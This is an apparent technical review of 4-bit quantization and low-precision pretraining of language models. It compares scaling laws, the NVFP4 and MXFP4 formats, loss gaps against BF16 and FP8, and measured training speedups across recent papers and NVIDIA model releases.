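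Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), including *Scaling Laws for Precision* co-author Aditi Raghunathan, targeted curvature directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used sharpness-aware minimization, in which each step first moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then corrects them with the gradient computed there. This favours weights around which the loss is flatter, but roughly doubles the computation per step. In models with 60 million parameters, it reduced the degradation from 4-bit rounding by a factor of two to three at the largest amounts of training data.

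The method's extra compute is manageable if developers use it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the method while training it on a final 50 billion. The model then lost 40% less benchmark performance in 4-bit rounding than one finished in the usual way, though its score before rounding was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2. Gains elsewhere have been smaller. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), similar methods reduced the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 4-bit rounding in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The increase fell from about 11% to just over 10%.

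### What remains of the data effect

The learning rate explains much of the original result, but not all of it. In the 70-million-parameter replication, degradation still grew with data under the schedule that removed the effect at 160 million parameters. Watts and colleagues also found that 4-bit rounding became much more damaging as they increased the training data for 60-million-parameter models from 12 to 192 billion tokens. At the largest amounts of data, the models were again most sensitive when the learning rate stayed constant until a final decay. The longest of these runs used 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 600 in the 160-million-parameter runs that showed no effect. The simplest reading is that more data does make a small model harder to quantize once it is heavily overtrained, and that the schedule determines how soon and how strongly this happens.

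*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a different trigger. Armstrong applied plain 4-bit rounding to all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M. Rounding raised perplexity by 11% at step 70,000 and by 517% at the final step, 143,000, a rise in loss of about 1.8. The sharp increase began soon after the full-precision model stopped improving, when the learning rate was still 45% of its peak. Armstrong therefore blames continued training after that point, not learning-rate decay alone. But this is one run of one small model, and data and learning rate again changed together. At 8 bits, the increase in perplexity stayed below 1% throughout, which supports the view that heavy training is a problem only at low bit widths.

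Armstrong also tried returning the learning rate to its peak from step 70,000. Three such restarts left a 4-bit gap of 16.7%, compared with 12.3% when the decay continued. These runs used far fewer tokens per step than the original training, and the model got worse even before rounding, so they are weak evidence against high learning rates in general. They do suggest that raising the rate late in training doesn't make up for a poor schedule.

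Nearly every released model has gone through learning-rate decay, so quantization error that stays flat before decay doesn't help a user who quantizes the finished model. Decay may not always be necessary, though. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with checkpoint merging and got better benchmark results than with a standard decay schedule, even without quantization.

More training data therefore does make small, heavily overtrained models harder to quantize, as both laws predict, but the laws' exponents are specific to particular training recipes. The forecast for 100 trillion tokens assumes that developers keep using a recipe that makes models fragile when quantized, and it extends the law to nearly 500 times as much data as the Pythia checkpoints were trained on.

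### Models made for 4 bits

Developers who plan to release a model in 4 bits can use quantization-aware training to avoid most of the problem. Google did this for the 4-bit versions of Gemma 3 in 2025, and Moonshot AI did it later that year for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both companies added the rounding after the main training run, when most of the learning was done. Moonshot rounded only the weights of the expert layers, which hold most of the parameters.

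The law of Kumar and colleagues explains why this should work. When a model runs at the precision it was trained in, the only penalty is a smaller effective parameter count. With 4-bit weights, that count falls by 30% however long the training lasts. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, the loss rises by only about 0.01, compared with 0.40 for rounding after training. The paper's experiments used low precision for the whole run, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a short final phase.

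The loss in performance from low-precision training may depend on training length, however. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters using BitNet b1.58, a method that restricts each weight to −1, 0 or 1 throughout training. At first the models matched or beat their 16-bit counterparts, helped by a higher learning rate, but they later fell behind, the smaller one sooner. Armstrong also cites a 2025 scaling law for quantization-aware training by Mengzhao Chen and colleagues, who rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and found that the error still grew with the number of training tokens. If that holds for longer runs, training in low precision delays the growth in error from additional data but doesn't prevent it, and a fixed effective parameter count underestimates the loss in performance for heavily overtrained models.

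## Does training in 4 bits pay?

Under the scaling law that Kumar et al. fitted, a model trained in 4 bits keeps 19% of its effective size, well below the roughly 41% it needs to beat 8-bit training. But the 19% figure is for integer rounding with one scale factor per activation tensor, and better rounding can preserve more of the effective size at the same number of bits.

### Better ways to round

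NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both use block scaling, where each block of numbers shares a scale factor, so an outlier coarsens the grid only for the other numbers in its block. Both store each number as the common FP4 float, whose largest value is 6. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers and requires scale factors to be powers of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale factor as an 8-bit float, with one more factor for the whole tensor. Suppose the largest number in a block is slightly above 3. MXFP4 can either double it, which overflows the grid, or keep it near 3, which leaves the grid values 4 and 6 unused. NVFP4 can scale it to almost exactly 6.

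A random Hadamard transform spreads out the outliers that remain. It multiplies each group of numbers by a matrix of +1s and −1s, scaled to preserve the group's vector length and with some signs flipped at random. Without the sign flips, the group (0, 0, 0, 8) becomes (4, −4, −4, 4). Multiplying one input by the scaled matrix $H$ and the other by its inverse $H^{\top}$ leaves their product unchanged, because $(AH)(H^{\top}B) = AB$.

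The third technique is stochastic rounding of gradients. Rounding to the nearest whole number always turns 2.3 into 2, while stochastic rounding turns it into 3 in 30% of cases, so the average stays 2.3. This matters because gradients add up over many tokens and steps, and random errors mostly cancel in the sum while a consistent bias builds up. However, stochastic rounding makes individual errors larger. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* found that training a model with 1.2 billion parameters diverged when stochastic rounding was applied to weights or activations, so NVIDIA's recipe uses it only for gradients.

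### New scaling laws

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, ran 366 training runs, mostly with 41 to 679 million parameters, and first tried to fit them with the law of Kumar and colleagues. It fitted poorly, especially for the formats with the fewest bits. They replaced it with the ordinary Chinchilla law plus a penalty:

$$\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{\gamma\,(e+0.5)^{\delta}\,(m+0.5)^{\nu}}$$

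Here $e$ and $m$ are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, $k$ is the block size, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. Shrinking the blocks from 128 values to 16 reduces $\log_2 k$ from 7 to 4, which cuts the penalty by 43% without changing the bits per value.

Because the penalty grows with the data, the best precision now rises with the compute budget, but slowly: it stays between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from $10^{21}$ to $10^{31}$ operations. The law also implies a critical data size for low-precision training itself, not only for rounding after training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this size is 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4.

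The range of 4 to 8 bits is more favourable to FP4 than the earlier optimum, but the experiments behind it also quantized less. Sun and colleagues rounded only one of the two inputs to each multiplication, so a chip could not run them at 4-bit speed. They also kept the activations in the forward pass in high precision, and in the original law, quantizing activations had accounted for most of the loss in quality.

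Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, kept the idea of an effective parameter count but dropped the number of bits from the formula. They measured each format's error in reproducing random numbers from a bell curve, and found that this error alone predicts the share of parameters that remains effective. On weight-only quantization, their law had less than half the fitting error of the original law. Their models had at most 200 million parameters, and because they used quantization-aware training, the results don't cover rounded gradients.

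This explains why a better rounding method can raise $f(4)$, but it also suggests that the gains are limited. Panferov and colleagues found that 4-bit floats had no advantage over 4-bit integers, and that both were already close to the smallest error that 4 bits allow on such data. Once rotations have made a tensor's values resemble a bell curve, a better 4-bit grid can reduce the error only slightly.

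### When FP4 beats FP8

In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) rounded all the inputs to the multiplications in the linear layers, in both the forward and backward passes. Their law models errors in the forward pass as a loss of parameters and errors in the backward pass as a loss of training data, with an efficiency for each. Their method, which uses MXFP4 with rotations and stochastic rounding of gradients, had a parameter efficiency of 0.64 and a data efficiency of 0.94. The strongest rival method reached 0.50 and 0.15, and two others had a parameter efficiency of 0.01. All of these methods train in 4 bits, so bit width alone is a poor predictor of the result.

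If a developer can choose both the model size and the amount of data, the speedup that 4-bit training needs to beat 8-bit training depends on the product of the two efficiencies. That product is 0.60 here, so 4-bit training must run at least 1.66 times as fast.

Castro and colleagues work out when 4-bit training is worthwhile for a developer who fixes the compute for both training and running the model. If a 4-bit operation takes half as long as an 8-bit one, the developer can double the parameters and train on the same number of tokens. This raises the effective size by 28% and lowers the effective data by 6%. By their constants, this is worthwhile for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 5 tokens per parameter. If only the forward pass is in 4 bits, training speeds up much less, the larger model must be trained on 40% fewer tokens, and the threshold rises to roughly 300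 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 fall in the region where Castro and colleagues find FP4 to be the better choice.

On the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, their software trained a single transformer block up to about 1.8 times as fast as FP8. That is above 1.66, but a full training run includes work that 4-bit arithmetic does not speed up. The efficiencies also come from very small models. In a check with a 7-billion-parameter model, training was stable, but perplexity was 17.77 against 16.40 in BF16, which means the loss was almost 3% higher.

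### Runs of a trillion tokens and more

NVIDIA tested NVFP4 on a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. The loss gap, meaning the extra loss of the lower-precision run, stayed below 1% for most of training and rose to slightly above 1.5% as the learning rate decayed. Benchmark scores were close:

| Benchmark group | FP8 | NVFP4 |
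|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, the scores were 62.62 and 62.58. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, along with the attention computation and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, so the run was not entirely in 4 bits. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company's earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format with BF16 multiplications. The result therefore shows how 4-bit rounding affects quality, but not how much time the format saves.

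Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined NVIDIA's recipe with newer techniques, including a method for unbiased gradients that has smaller errors than stochastic rounding and one that picks the better of two scale factors for each block. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, both on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss gap to BF16 was just under 1.2% for the dense model and 0.81% for the mixture-of-experts model, which is 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's recipe. Both gaps widened during learning-rate decay, as in the 12-billion-parameter run.

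These results depend on keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. Short tests would have missed the divergence. The ranking of the recipes also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026), however, describes a model that trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without diverging, and without exempting the first or last layers. It has a different architecture and half as many parameters as the model that diverged, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the difference.

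The similar benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same 4-bit run three times for each model. The final losses differed by less than 0.07%, but MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6% on one model and 10% on the other. Variation that large could easily hide the effect of a 1% loss gap. The similar scores do suggest that any harm to these abilities is small, and many users would care more about the abilities than about the loss itself.

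### Released models

NVIDIA now uses NVFP4, a 4-bit format, for models it releases. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the company used NVFP4 throughout the model's pretraining. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on it. NVIDIA also tried switching to MXFP8, an 8-bit format, at 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but benchmark scores did not, so the company stayed with NVFP4.

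For a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used the same recipe with real 4-bit multiplications. To estimate the loss gap without a second full run, the team continued the checkpoints from 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens in BF16 for 74 billion tokens each. The average gap was below 0.4%. This may be an underestimate, since a short stretch in BF16 may not recover everything a full BF16 run would have gained. In the first two branches, the gap was still growing, from under 0.3% at the start to about 0.34% at the end.

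Still, the gap was almost the same at the start of each branch (0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25%). Under the law of Sun and colleagues, the penalty should have grown over those 11 trillion tokens. The gap also seems to shrink in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a gap of less than 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and less than 0.6% for one with 8 billion, both against proper BF16 runs.

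Thinking Machines Lab has used 4 bits more sparingly. Its *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) reports that the company trained Inkling 2 Small using NVFP4 for the forward pass of the expert layers and MXFP8 for the backward pass, which it considers especially sensitive to bias.

### The price of a loss gap

A developer can make up for a loss gap with a larger model or more data, and the Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much larger the model or dataset must be. The table applies the law to a model the size of the dense model above, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. The original constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the refit constants come from a later analysis of their data by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

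| Loss gap to BF16 | Effective size | Data needed, original constants | Data needed, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 87% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.8% | 77% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.2% | 68% | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |

Both sets of constants give the same effective size, but they differ in how much extra data is needed to make up for the reduction. In the refit, a model already trained on a trillion tokens gains less from additional ones.

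NVIDIA's experiments provide a check on the data columns. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss gap was about 2.5% for MXFP4 and 1.5% for NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. For a gap of one percentage point, the original constants predict 54% more data and the refit predicts 115%, so both may overestimate the extra data needed. At NVIDIA's rate, closing a gap of 1.2% would take roughly 45% more data.

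An effective size of 68% is more than three times what Kumar et al.'s law gives for 4 bits, and well above the 41% that 4-bit training needs. Part of the improvement comes from the layers that stayed in BF16. If speed were inversely proportional to the number of bits, as the $f(P)/P$ rule assumes, 4-bit training would now be the better choice.

### Speed against BF16

Real speed-ups are much smaller than the fourfold gain this assumption implies. Rounding and rotating the numbers takes time, and so do the parts of the model that remain in higher precision.

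*Quartet II* (2026) measured whole training steps on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. NVFP4 was 1.48 times as fast as BF16 for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times as fast for one with 11 billion. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), NVIDIA's standard software for NVFP4 was 1.47 times as fast as BF16, or 1.44 times with the last four blocks in BF16. With custom software, NVFP4 was 1.77 times as fast as BF16 and MXFP4 was 2.01 times as fast. The extra speed of MXFP4 isn't enough to make up for 36% more tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a smaller gain of about 20%.

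The safeguards account for some of the lost speed. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model ran 21% faster without them, with the rotations dropped and 16 layers moved from BF16 to FP4. Outside pretraining, 4 bits can even be slower. *miniTE* (2026) timed reinforcement-learning updates and found that plain NVFP4 ran at 0.96 times the speed of BF16.

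With a loss gap of 1.2%, a 4-bit run needs about 1.47 times as many parameters to match BF16, so it has to be about 1.47 times as fast to break even. The standard software is barely that fast. Closing the gap with more data instead requires a speed-up of about 1.7 by the original constants and 2.6 by the refit. The custom NVFP4 software reaches 1.7 but not 2.6. At a gap of 0.4%, the required speed-up falls to about 1.15 with more parameters and 1.2 to 1.3 with more data, and most of the measured speed-ups are well above these figures.

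Finishing the run in higher precision can also close the gap, with less computation. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter experiment, switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training, shortly after the learning rate began to decay, brought the loss level with the FP8 run. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and put 6% of the total computation in higher precision. If the 4-bit part runs 1.47 times as fast as BF16, a run that switches completely for the last 18% is still about 1.36 times as fast overall. *Dory1.0-4B* followed a similar plan, moving to BF16 at about 4.5 trillion tokens for a decay phase scheduled to end at 6 trillion.

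So 4-bit training can pay against BF16, provided the developer either has a small loss gap or finishes in higher precision.

### Speed against FP8

Many developers already train in 8 bits and would gain less from switching to 4. Blackwell chips' peak multiplication speed is two to three times as high in FP4 as in FP8. If a whole training run became twice as fast, a larger model could more than make up for a gap of 1.2%, but rounding and the higher-precision layers reduce the speedup here too.

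The speedup for Inkling 2 Small is far lower. Thinking Machines Lab measured pretraining as 8% faster than with MXFP8 throughout, and reinforcement learning as 20% faster. Only the forward pass of the expert layers was in 4 bits, so these figures don't show what full 4-bit training could achieve. But an 8% gain leaves little room for a loss of quality. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, a gap of about 0.2% would cancel it. The company had another reason to accept the trade, which is that the model needs no separate calibration when delivered in quantized form, because it uses the same 4-bit format from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning.
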